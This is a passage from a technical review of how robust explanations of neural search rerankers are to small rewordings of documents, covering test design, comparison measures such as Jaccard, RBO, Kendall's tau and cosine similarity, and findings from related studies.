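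The documents should come from many queries, since ten passages about Thai life would share many of the same quirks. The 2019 TREC collection has 43 queries with an average of 215 graded passages each, which is enough for a fairly large study. The tester should fix the rules for choosing edits before seeing any explanation, to avoid keeping only the most dramatic examples. *MechIR* (Parry et al., 2025), a software framework for studying the inside of rankers, offers a practical model. The user writes the change as a short function, and the software applies it to existing documents to create pairs of inputs. A fixed rule can still produce nonsense, for example by adding "s" to verbs, so the meaning checks remain necessary.

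Everything except the edit has to stay the same for $D$ and $D'$: the trained model, the explainer's settings, the other documents in the list and the input format. Format can matter a lot. When Hagström and colleagues put page titles in front of passages from a set of Wikipedia questions, one reranker, Jina base, ranked a correct passage first for 78% of the questions, up from 68%. Changing the instructions for GPT-4o on a set of fact-checking claims raised the same measure from 73% to 83%. A document number or field name left in only one of the two inputs could similarly distort a robustness test.

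### Separating the edit from run-to-run variation

The most important control is to run the explainer several times on both $D$ and $D'$, with a new random sample for each run. The difference between the explanations of the two texts counts as an effect of the edit only where it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on the same text.

Suppose a tester runs the explainer five times on each text and measures the distance between any two explanations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The five runs on $D$ form 10 pairs, as do the five on $D'$, and there are 25 pairs with one run from each text. Let $W_D$ and $W_{D'}$ be the average distances within each text and $B$ the average distance between the texts. The excess distance is

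$$B - \frac{W_D + W_{D'}}{2}$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Two runs on $D$ | Two runs on $D'$ | One run on each | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

A tester who explained each text once would expect a distance of about 0.45 in all three cases and could easily attribute it to the edit each time. In case A, two explanations of the unedited document differ by 0.42, so almost all of the distance is run-to-run variation. The edit may still have a small effect, but detecting it would require more sampled copies. In case B, repeated explanations of the same text are fairly consistent, and the edit clearly changed the explanation.

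Case C shows why the repeated runs have to include $D'$. Explanations of the edited document vary much more between runs than explanations of the original, so some of the change is added noise and not a steady shift in the weights. A tester who repeated only the runs on $D$ would compare 0.45 with 0.12 and miss this.

Chance can also produce a small excess, and a permutation test estimates how likely that is. The tester pools the ten explanations, divides them into two groups of five in each of the 126 possible ways, and calculates the excess for each division. If the real division gives the largest excess, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. With three runs per text there are only 10 divisions, so this probability can't fall below 10%. Four runs per text give 35 divisions and a minimum of about 3%, so meeting the common 5% standard takes at least four runs per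 text.

Measuring the variation between runs on $D$ requires different random seeds, because two runs with the same seed return the same explanation. Even with a fixed seed, if the edit adds a word, the same random numbers may remove different words from the two texts.

The tester can, however, use matched copies when the edit replaces one word with another and leaves the number of distinct words unchanged. The explainer then removes the same positions from both texts, with "several" and "multiple" treated as the same item. For LIRME with ridge regression and fixed settings, the difference between the two sets of weights is

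$$w' - w = A\,(s' - s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of the matched copies of $D$ and $D'$, and $A$ depends only on which words each copy keeps and on the settings. If the reranker scores each matched pair the same, the weights can't change at all. Any change must come from the reranker's response to the new word, at least in the particular copies used, so a few different sets of copies are still necessary. EXS doesn't follow this formula, because its labels and its support vector machine don't respond to the scores in proportion.

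With occlusion, which is deterministic, the tester can skip the repeated runs and only has to decide how large a difference matters.

For a whole collection, the tester calculates one excess per pair of documents and averages those values. The 25 distances within a pair all come from the same ten explanations, so treating them as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. With five runs per text, 2,000 sampled copies per run and 50 pairs, the reranker has to score a million copies, which is a considerable but manageable amount of computation for a small reranker.

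## Measuring how far two explanations differ

A tester needs to measure how far two explanations differ to separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation. Several measures exist, and they can give very different results for the same pair, so the choice depends on which differences matter to the people who read the explanations.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations disagree. For 21 of them, the most important information was which features (model inputs, such as the words in a text) ranked highest. Nineteen counted a change of sign as disagreement, and 18 counted a change of order among the top features. They typically looked at only the top five to ten features. Almost all thought it pointless to compare raw weights from different explainers, because the units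 differ.

These people worked in technology and finance, not specifically in search, and they compared two explainers on one prediction. A robustness test compares one explainer on two documents, so the units are less of a problem, at least for LIRME, though EXS weights still have no fixed unit.

### Overlap of the top words

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both lists together:

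$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index divides the number of words two lists share by the number of different words in the two lists combined. It is 1 for lists with the same words and 0 for lists with none in common. In the Thai test by Saha and colleagues, two lists of ten words share three, which leaves 17 different words, so the index is 3/17, or 0.18. If "represent" and "represents" count as different words, it drops to 2/18, or 0.11. A simpler measure, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, divides the number of shared words by the length of one list, giving 0.30 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. A report has to state which formula it uses because the two give different values for the same lists.

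Either figure should also be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random lists of ten words from the Thai passage would share about three words, so 0.18 is no better than chance. In a document with 500 different words, two random lists of ten would share 0.2 words on average, so three shared words would be far above chance.

The Jaccard index doesn't depend on order, size or sign. In the Thai test, where each list has five positive and five negative words, leaving out sign hides the fact that the two lists have no positive words in common. A user who looked only at the words in the passage's favour would have seen all five change after the edit. The negative words have an index of 0.25, because the lists share "represent(s)" and "sanuk" out of eight different negative words.

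The index also depends on the length of the list. A word that slips from tenth to eleventh place drops out of a top-ten list even if its weight hardly changed, and this alone lowers the index from 1 to 9/11, or 0.82. Computing the index for both the top five and the top ten shows how much it depends on the cut-off.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, suggest giving credit for synonyms. Their version of the index replaces the count of shared words with a sum of similarities between each word and its counterpart, where 1 means the same word or a perfect synonym. With full credit for "represents", the Thai pair gets 3/18, or 0.17. The denominator still counts both forms, so two lists would score only 0.5 if every word in one were replaced by a perfect synonym in the other. A tester who made the edits and knows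 which word replaced which can more easily give both words the same label before comparing the lists. This restores the score of 3/17. An added word such as "most" has no counterpart and stays a separate item.

### Agreement in order

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more influence to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for rankings with only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines. It compares the first words of the two lists, then the first two, the first three and so on:

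$$\mathrm{RBO}(A, B, p) = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ is the first $d$ words of list $A$, $k$ is the length of the lists, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence fades down the lists. Comparing the first word of each list accounts for up to half of the result when $p = 0.5$ and up to a tenth when $p = 0.9$.

Burger and colleagues provide a pair of LIME explanations to try this on, for a text classifier that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's description of symptoms. The edits changed one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The top six words were "heartburn", "eat", "vomit", "choking", "feel" and "lot" before the edits, and "heartburn", "choking", "puked", "eat", "like" and "pain" afterwards. The shares of overlap at depths one to six are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. With $p = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.74.

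Two identical lists of six words would score $1 - p^6$, or 0.98, instead of 1, because the sum stops at six. Dividing by this maximum corrects the result to 0.75. The correction is small here but grows with $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and lists of ten words, the uncorrected formula gives 0.65 for two identical explanations.

The Jaccard index of the same six-word lists is 3/9, or 0.33. RBO is higher because both lists begin with "heartburn". The higher value seems reasonable, since this word has at least three times the weight of any other in both explanations.

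The full lists are longer than six words, and for these Burger and colleagues report similarities from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure. A tester who called explanations unstable below 0.5 could therefore reach either verdict about this pair. The 0.10 belongs to a measure they call Kendall's tau, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. The usual Kendall's tau looks at every pair of words and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

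$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose the last of ten words moves to first place and the others keep their order. Every position now has a different word, so the number of matching positions is zero. But only nine of the 45 word pairs have reversed, so tau is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6. The result of 0.10 is therefore not evidence against the usual tau.

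Tau also needs words that are in both lists. The Thai example has three shared words, which form only three pairs, so tau could take only four values. Tau works better on the weights of all the words the two documents share, but it can still miss a sign flip. If the weights of three words change from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, −0.1), the order is the same and tau is 1. Ranking the words by absolute weight doesn't help, because the third word still ranks last. RBO misses this flip for the same reason.

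Much of the order in an explanation may also be noise. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose k-stability, a measure of how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run the explainer many times on one input and record the spread of each feature's weight. Two features count as separated if their spreads hardly overlap, and k-stability is the number of top features that are all separated from one another.

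If the weights are normally distributed with equal spread, the threshold that Conti and colleagues use requires the average weights of two features to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. If we again use the 5.60 for the stray word "contents" in Agarwal's explanation as a rough standard deviation, the weights of two words would need to differ by about 15. "Life" and "thai" were 1.26 apart, so a change in their order after an edit would mean little. Conti and colleagues experimented on tables of numbers, not text, and they warn that a perfect score doesn't prove faithfulness.

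### Signs and sizes

The most direct measure of sign flips is the share of words common to both explanations that keep their sign. For the Thai pair this is 2 out of 3, or 1 out of 2 if only identical spellings count. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead divides by list length, which gives 2/10. A low value could mean that many words changed sign or, as here, that the lists share few words, so it is clearer to report how many words the lists share and how many of those keep their sign.

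A count based on top-ten lists can also miss flips. If the weight of "thai" had dropped from 11.54 to −0.30, the word would probably have left the edited version's list and been counted as missing rather than as a flip. The tester should therefore compare the signs of all words that occur in both versions. Many of these words have tiny weights that change sign by chance, so a flip should count only if the word's sign was consistent across repeated runs on each version.

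Cosine similarity takes account of both sign and size. With $w$ and $w'$ for the weights in the two explanations, and 0 for any word that one of them lacks, it is

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{\sum_j w_j w'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j {w'_j}^2}}$$

For the three-word example, the cosine is 0.40/0.42, or 0.95, so flipping the sign of the smallest weight barely lowers it. Flipping the sign of the 0.5 weight instead would give a cosine of −0.19. Multiplying all the weights in one explanation by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine, which makes the measure suitable for EXS.

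The Pearson correlation is less suitable than the cosine. It subtracts each explanation's average weight from all its weights before taking the cosine, which moves the zero point that separates positive words from negative ones. If every weight in the example drops by 0.6, all three words turn negative, yet the Pearson correlation between the original and lowered weights is exactly 1.

Agarwal's thesis proposes a dissimilarity score specifically for explanations of rankings, because two explanations can put their words in the same order and still give them very different weights. For $m$ common words and $N$ different words across both explanations, the score is

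$$\frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i - w'_i|, \qquad r = \frac{m}{N}$$

In the example, all three words are common, so $r$ is 1 and the score is |0.1 − (−0.1)| = 0.2. The score is 0 for identical explanations and has no upper limit.

One problem is that the score depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights in both explanations by ten raises the score from 0.2 to 2, although the explanations differ in the same way as before. Normalising the weights first avoids this, but the score then depends on the normalisation method. Dividing the weights in each explanation by the sum of their absolute values gives 0.2 again, while dividing by the largest weight gives 0.4.

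Dividing by $r$ also penalizes poor overlap only weakly. The score equals $N$ times the average difference in weight across the common words. For two lists of ten words, $N$ is 10 if they share all ten and 19 if they share only one, so for the same average difference, poor overlap can't double the score. If that one common word has the same weight in both lists, the score is 0, as if the explanations were identical. With no common words, the score is undefined.

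The table compares the measures on a few changes to the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The rankings for RBO and tau run from the most positive word to the most negative. RBO uses $p = 0.9$ and the correction for short lists.

| New weights | Jaccard | RBO | Tau | Cosine | Signs kept | Thesis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, −0.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 3 of 3 | 0.2 |
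| (−0.1, −0.2, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.51 | 0 of 3 | 1.8 |
| (5, 4, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 9.0 |

The thesis score is the same for a sign flip and a harmless swap of the top two words, and it is highest for the explanation that differs only in scale.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

A large change in an explanation is more worrying after a small edit than after a large one. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* therefore divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and looks for the worst case near the original. For a document and a fixed query, this local Lipschitz estimate is

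$$\hat{L}(D) = \max_{D' \in \mathcal{N}(D)} \frac{\lVert E(q, D) - E(q, D') \rVert}{d(D, D')}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(D)$ is a set of documents close to $D$, $d$ is the distance between two documents, and the bars in the numerator stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. Where continuous changes make no sense, a weaker version searches only a finite sample of existing inputs. A test with a fixed set of edited documents resembles this version. No value of the ratio is good or bad in itself, so it is useful only for comparing explainers.

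That comparison is fair only if the tester searches equally hard for each explainer, because a longer search can raise the maximum found but never lower it. The original experiments on images allowed 40 function calls for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the faster methods, which probably made LIME and SHAP look somewhat more stable than they were.

Random sampling causes a further difficulty for EXS and LIRME, because two runs on the same text give different explanations. As an edit becomes smaller, the distance between the texts (the denominator) approaches zero, but the difference between the explanations (the numerator) doesn't. If run-to-run variation is 0.42 and the distance between the texts is 0.01, the ratio is 42 even if the edit had no effect.

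The denominator is also hard to define for text. Counting changed characters doesn't work, since two words can look alike and have different meanings. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) proposes three alternatives for text classifiers. The first is the angle between the vectors a neural network produces for the two texts, the second is the relative increase in perplexity, and the third is the increase in grammatical errors. The edit to "can represents" would presumably register mainly as a grammatical error, while adding "most" leaves the grammar intact. None of the three measures takes the search query into account.

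Ivankay and colleagues give the example sentence "press the delete key". Changing "press" to "hit" lowered the correlation between the explanations to −0.05, while the similarity of the texts was 0.98. Changing "press" to "newspaper" produced nonsense, with a text similarity of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6. They convert the correlation to a distance between 0 and 1, divide it by the distance between the texts, and report ratios of 30 for the first edit and 1.1 for the second. The first edit is clearly the more serious failure, but its exact ratio is sensitive to rounding. A text similarity reported as 0.98 could be between 0.975 and 0.985, which would put the ratio between 21 and 35.

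The right distance may also depend on the subject. *DARE* (2023) uses the same kind of ratio for biomedical text but adapts the text distance to that field. A general model may treat two drug names as near-synonyms that a doctor would consider distinct.

### Dividing by the change in the reranker

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes a model treats similar inputs alike. (This is Chirag Agarwal, not the Harsh Agarwal who wrote the thesis.) They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. Besides a measure relative to the input, they define one relative to the model's output. For a reranker whose raw score is $h(q, D)$, it becomes

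$$\max_{D'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{E(q, D) - E(q, D')}{E(q, D)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(|h(q, D) - h(q, D')|,\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

The division in the numerator applies to each word separately, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. In the three-word example, only the last weight changes, by 200%, so the numerator is 2. The result is 20 if the edit changed the raw score by 0.1, but only 2 if it changed the score by 1, since a larger score change makes a change in the explanation easier to justify.

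The idea behind the formula suits rerankers better than the formula itself. A weight that goes from 0.001 to −0.001 also changes by 200%, so words with negligible weights can dominate the result. A weight of zero, which the lasso often produces, makes the fraction undefined. If the edit leaves the score unchanged, which is the ideal case for a robustness test, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

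Another version divides the change in the explanation by the change in the vectors inside the network. For a cross-encoder, the final vector of the opening marker would be a natural choice. This version could reveal that the reranker gave two documents the same score for different reasons, which the scores alone can't show, but it requires access to the network. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on classifiers of tabular data about credit, bail and income, so their usefulness for rerankers is unproven.

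### A small set to report

No single measure in the table registers every kind of change, and combining several into one score would hide which kind occurred. Four figures cover most of what a user of these explanations would notice:

- The Jaccard index of the top five and top ten words, after giving replaced words the same label, with the value expected for random lists. It is easy to understand and reflects what the data scientists considered most important.
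- The number of sign flips among words with a consistent sign, out of all such words in both versions. The report should name any query word among them, since a flip of "thai" matters more than a flip of "things".
- The cosine similarity of the full lists of weights, which gives large weights more influence and doesn't depend on scale.
- The change in the reranker's raw score, as a separate number. Readers can then judge whether the reranker's response changed, without a ratio that becomes enormous when the score stays the same.

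The tester should also compute the first three for repeated runs on each version, as a baseline. RBO is worth adding if users read the words in order, provided the tester states $p$ and applies the correction for short lists. Kendall's tau adds little unless many words have clearly separated weights. The tester should choose the measures and list lengths before seeing the results, because with a range as wide as 0.10 to 0.90 for one pair, someone choosing afterwards could support almost any conclusion.

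## What wider tests have found

A brief search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test that rewords documents and compares a reranker's explanations before and after. The search did not cover rerankers built on large language models, so such tests may exist. For now, the evidence has to come from two related kinds of study. Several ranking studies compare explainers or settings across many documents without changing the wording. Studies of text classifiers and language models do reword the text, but they involve no search query.

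### EXS and occlusion on fifty documents

Agarwal compared EXS with occlusion on the top five documents for each of ten DL-HARD queries. For each document, Agarwal took the ten words that EXS ranked highest, ranked them again by occlusion, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two orders. The mean tau over the 50 documents was 0.16, which means that, on average, the two methods agreed on the order of about 26 of the 45 word pairs and disagreed on about 19.

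Results vary widely between documents. For one query, tau was 0.69 for one document, where 38 of the 45 pairs were in the same order, and −0.16 for another, where 19 were. The thesis gives individual results for 15 of the 50 documents. Tau is negative for four of these and above 0.5 for only two.

Chance accounts for some of this spread. Two unrelated orders of ten words typically give a tau about 0.25 away from zero, so −0.16 could occur even if EXS and occlusion had nothing in common on that document. The mean is more informative because, if the 50 documents were independent, unrelated orders would give a mean within a few hundredths of zero. The weak agreement is therefore probably not due to chance.

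The comparison is lopsided because EXS chooses the words and occlusion only reorders them, so a word that occlusion would rank first doesn't count if EXS leaves it out. But ordering ten words that all matter is harder than separating important words from unimportant ones, which lowers tau. Agarwal also doesn't report repeated runs or give the number of sampled copies for this experiment. If it was 100, as elsewhere in the thesis, two EXS runs on the same document might not agree much better than EXS and occlusion do.

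The results also depend on the choice of measure. The document with the best tau in the table (0.69) tied for the worst score of the 15 (0.51) on the thesis's own dissimilarity measure, which compares the size of the weights rather than the order of the words.

### Different settings, different words

Changing a setting can alter an explanation as much as changing the method. *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (Fernando, Singh and Anand, 2019) explains three pre-BERT neural rankers: DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM. Unlike EXS and LIRME, DeepSHAP uses the network's internal activity. It compares the activity on a document with the activity on a reference input, then propagates the difference back to the words to estimate their Shapley values.

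For images, the usual reference is a plain black picture. Documents have no obvious equivalent, so Fernando and colleagues tried five:

- a text of placeholder tokens for unknown words
- very common words
- words with little connection to the query's results
- a random document from outside the first thousand results
- a random document from the bottom of those thousand results

One study tested explanations of the top three documents for each of 50 difficult queries on a collection of news articles. For all three rankers, the lists of important words produced with different references usually had a Jaccard index below 0.5.

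One example is an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university, which DRMM retrieved for the query "cult lifestyles". "Cult" is the top word under every reference. When the reference is made of placeholder tokens, the next words are "followers", "black" and "fraternities". When the reference is a document from the bottom of the results, they are "numbers", "english" and "college". Of the ten words listed under that reference, only "cult" appears under any other.

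These lists may all be correct. A DeepSHAP weight describes how a word contributes to the difference in score between the document and a reference, so the weights can change when the reference does. If the reference is a set of meaningless tokens, the weights explain why the article scores anything at all, whereas if it is a weakly related article, they explain why the first article scores better than that one. A user who sees only a list of words can't tell which of these it explains.

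Fernando and colleagues also compared DeepSHAP with LIME, which they ran with 5,000 sampled copies and the score-based labels from EXS. DeepSHAP's top 50 words included 64% to 89% of LIME's top ten for DRMM, depending on the reference input, and 58% to 64% for PACRR-DRMM. Extending DeepSHAP's lists for PACRR-DRMM to 100 words did not increase the overlap.

Fernando and colleagues treated LIME as the standard because its linear model predicted the results for unseen copies with over 90% accuracy. The original work on EXS lacked this kind of check. The check is weaker than it sounds, because a model can easily reach 90% if nearly all the copies belong to one class, and the paper doesn't give the proportions. They also ignored the signs of the weights, which have different meanings in the two methods, so their results don't measure sign flips.

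The methods also disagree when the inputs are numbers instead of words. *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström) explains a ranker made of decision trees on more than 4,500 documents from three collections. The ranker's inputs are figures such as the number of query words in a title. The explainers included EXS, LIRME, LIME and SHAP, and most pairs had an average tau between 0.3 and 0.6.

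The highest agreement was 0.8, between LIRME and EXS with score-based labels, on one of the collections. Close agreement makes sense for this pair because score-based labels are only rescaled scores. But agreement was only 0.5 on the other two collections, so the type of surrogate evidently matters too. EXS with rank-based labels tended to agree least with the others.

### Rescoring the selected text

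Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, tested whether the parts of a document that an explanation selects are enough to reproduce the ranking. Using 54 queries on MS MARCO passages, they masked pieces of each passage to find those that most affected the score. They then had the same ranker score only those pieces and compared the new order of the top ten with the original.

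The table gives the average rank correlation when the explanation is one sentence and when it is six windows of five words.

| Ranker | One sentence | Six short windows |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ColBERT | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MonoT5 (cross-encoder) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| MonoElectra (cross-encoder) | 0.42 | 0.26 |

MonoElectra is the most similar of these to the reranker in the Thai test, since both are cross-encoders built on ELECTRA. Six non-overlapping windows together contain 30 words, almost three quarters of a passage as short as the Thai one, but they preserved the order less well than a single sentence did.

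Pandian and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a sentence keeps more informative content and because networks of this type score well-formed text higher. The second reason can't fully explain the gap, because BM25 shows it too, even though it ignores word order.

BM25 is also a useful baseline because it reaches a correlation of only 0.40 even though its formula is fully known. Cutting every passage to a similar length removes the repetitions and differences in length that BM25 uses. The top ten passages also often have nearly equal scores, so small changes can reorder them. A correlation of 0.26 for MonoElectra therefore does not prove that its explanations are poor.

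Three groups of researchers have used the word "consistency" for different measures, none of which involves a reworded document. Pandian and colleagues' measure is closer to what researchers usually call faithfulness. Verma and Ganguly measured agreement between explanations computed with different parameters, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues measured agreement between explanations with different sample sizes.

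The comparisons of EXS with occlusion and of DeepSHAP with LIME have the same limit, because they measure agreement between methods or settings on unedited text. Two explainers can disagree about every document even if each returns the same list of terms before and after a synonym swap. They can also agree on the original text and then both return different lists after the edit.

### Reworded texts in classification

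Researchers have tested LIME on reworded text for several years, mostly with classifiers. In 2023, Burger and colleagues deliberately searched for small, meaning-preserving changes that would alter a LIME explanation without altering the classifier's prediction, and the search was effective. It showed that such edits exist, but not how often ordinary edits would have the same effect.

A much larger study with random edits, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, gives a very different impression. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used occlusion to explain six classifiers and counted how often the most important word changed after an edit. Two of the classifiers were encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the type of network behind most cross-encoders. The other four were decoders, language models that generate text, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team applied 18 versions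 of the edits to 200 texts from each of three collections (short film comments, news items and full film reviews), which made 64,800 cases across the six classifiers.

| Edit | Encoders: top word changed | Decoders: top word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| All edits, including typing errors | 47% | 12.5% |

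If the first row is right, light rewording hardly disturbs occlusion. The result deserves some suspicion, however, because Zhang and colleagues' formula compares the position of the top word in the text, not the word itself. Deleting the second word of a review moves every later word forward by one place, so the formula would register a change even if one of those words stayed on top. The figures for deletion and shuffling may therefore be too high.

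Comparing positions is reasonable for synonyms, because it treats a word and its replacement as the same item. A text translated into German and back seldom keeps every word in its old place, so the formula should register many false changes, but the rate was only about 3%. This suggests that many texts came back almost unchanged, or that the software doesn't follow the printed formula.

Some of the synonym cases may contain no edit either, because the number of replaced words is a fixed share of the text's length, rounded down. At the mildest level, 5%, a 19-word comment would get no replacement, so the 3% is better read as a lower limit for real rewording than as an estimate.

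The decoders may also appear steady because of how the method breaks ties. When several words tie for first place, it chooses by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, all the words tie, and the method picks the first word both before and after the edit. To check whether changed predictions caused the instability, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. BERT's rate barely moved, from 47.5% to 47.1%, but this check doesn't address ties.

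The part of the study most relevant to EXS and LIRME is a small comparison of LIME and occlusion on 180 edited film comments classified by BERT. The top word changed in 74% of cases under LIME and 59% under occlusion, and the overlap of the top five words was also lower for LIME (0.51 against 0.55). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the encoder, not the explainer. However, LIME's random sampling could account for the extra 15 percentage points, since they report no repeated LIME runs on unedited texts. They also don't separate synonym replacements from rougher edits in this comparison, so how often LIME's top word changes under light rewording is unknown.

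Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, report that paraphrasing makes SHAP explanations less consistent. They tested three BERT-family classifiers on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, replacing words with dictionary synonyms with a probability of 20%. For BERT, their stability score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 on the SST-2 test texts and from 0.149 to 0.134 on IMDB. Scores for the other two classifiers also fell.

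The score is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of different texts with the same label, such as two positive reviews. Sakib and colleagues calculated it once for the original texts and once for the paraphrased ones, so it doesn't compare a text with its own paraphrase.

That average can miss changes that paraphrasing causes in the explanations. Suppose two positive reviews both have the weights (1, 0) before paraphrasing and (0, 1) after it. The cosine between the two reviews is 1 both times, although the cosine between each review and its own paraphrase is 0. The average could also fall even if every explanation followed its own text perfectly, because replacing words with assorted synonyms makes the reviews less alike.

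Noise is also a problem. Each explanation used 100 evaluations of the classifier, and even 200 were too few for consistent results when Yang and colleagues tested KernelSHAP. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise from the explainer affects their score, but they give no baseline from repeated runs. The decline appears in every combination they tested, so paraphrasing probably has some effect, but it is unclear how much it changes the explanation of a given text.

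### Reworded prompts in language models

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) scored blocks of a prompt, such as an instruction, a question or a retrieved passage, instead of single words. Their method, RISE, credits a block only for information about the output that the other blocks don't provide, so an exact duplicate should get no credit. They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with questions about Wikipedia passages.

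Sengupta and colleagues compared explanations only where the model's answer stayed the same after the rewording, so a different answer can't account for a changed explanation. This restriction would also suit tests of rerankers. After paraphrasing, the order of the blocks correlated with the original order at 0.69 on average, and the top five blocks had an overlap of 0.86 with the original top five.

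The overlap is less impressive than it looks because prompts have few blocks. A sample prompt in the paper has only five, so any two rankings of its blocks would have the same top five. With seven blocks, two random selections of five would share about 71% of their members on average.

The paper's results also conflict with one another. In its main comparison of methods, RISE has a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.81 for an ordinary method that removes one block at a time. But the separate results for duplicated, paraphrased and reordered prompts are 0.74, 0.69 and 0.72, which can't average to 0.31. The measure of how far credit splits between duplicates is also 0.50 in one place and 0.10 or less in the other. The two sets of results presumably come from different set-ups, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

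Sengupta and colleagues claim in their abstract that RISE is more stable than removal-based methods. They later say that its lower rank correlation is intentional, because RISE moves credit away from repeated blocks. This is a fair defence of the method's purpose, but in making it they give up the claim that RISE is more stable in the ordinary sense.

### What carries over to ranking

The likely causes of instability also apply to rerankers. Cross-encoders use the same families of networks as the encoders in these experiments, and EXS and LIRME follow LIME's procedure. Sampling noise and joint effects between words can arise whether the network classifies reviews or scores documents. If LIME's explanations change often on BERT classifiers, EXS's explanations probably change at least sometimes on BERT rerankers.

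Rates measured on classifiers may not carry over to rerankers. Testers of a classifier can set aside edits that change its label. A reranker returns a continuous score that almost any edit changes slightly, so testers have to decide how much change is acceptable. A change too small to affect a classifier's label can also swap the order of two documents with close scores.

This difference affects LIRME least, because LIRME uses the reranker's scores directly, much as LIME uses a classifier's probabilities. Results for LIME on classifiers are therefore a better guide to LIRME than to EXS, provided the reranker's scores are not bunched near 0 and 1.

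The query makes a larger difference. In a film review, "terrible" usually counts against the film, and replacing it with "awful" barely changes the evidence. In a search result, the effect of a synonym can depend on whether it replaces a query word. An average over random synonym swaps in reviews includes edits that have no counterpart in ranking. Explanations of rerankers may well be more fragile than those of classifiers when an edit changes a query word.

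The Thai test offers little evidence that explanations are steadier when an edit leaves the query words alone. In Agarwal's account, "thai" turned negative although nobody had edited it. Classification experiments can't settle the question either, because they produce one explanation per text for a given label. A reranker needs a separate explanation for every query, and an edit that is harmless under one query can remove the answer to another.

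EXS has a further source of instability that a classifier lacks, because its labels depend on the other documents in the list. Keeping those documents fixed doesn't always keep the labels fixed, because the edited document may itself set the threshold. Suppose EXS uses the top-k binary rule with $k = 1$ on the top Thai passage, so that a copy must score above 0.98601 to count as relevant. If an edit raises the passage's score to 0.98900 and the tester puts the new version into the list, the threshold rises to 0.98900. A copy that scores 0.987 both before and after the edit then changes from relevant to irrelevant, even though the passage is still in first place.

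In their study of decision-tree rankers, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had trouble choosing the threshold. When they compared the copies with a document ranked too high or too low, nearly all the labels came out the same and the surrogate failed to converge. They settled on a document at the top tenth of the list. When one class has only a few copies, a small shift in the threshold can relabel a large share of them, and the EXS weights may then change far more than the reranker's scores or a comparable classifier's explanations would suggest.

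## Making explanations steadier, and how far to trust them

Without a large test on reworded documents, nobody can say how much any remedy would steady a reranker's explanations. But the likely causes of instability give a fair idea of what each remedy can and can't fix, and of its drawbacks.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give the explainer more sampled copies. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) counts the number of samples a method needs as part of its robustness. Going from 100 copies to 5,000 cuts the random error of a weight to about a seventh, but the reranker has to score 50 times as many texts. That is acceptable in a study, but a search page that explained ten results at 5,000 copies each would need 50,000 extra scores per query, compared with 100 scores to rerank 100 candidates.

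More copies can't correct a surrogate that fits badly, as the Jaguar example showed.

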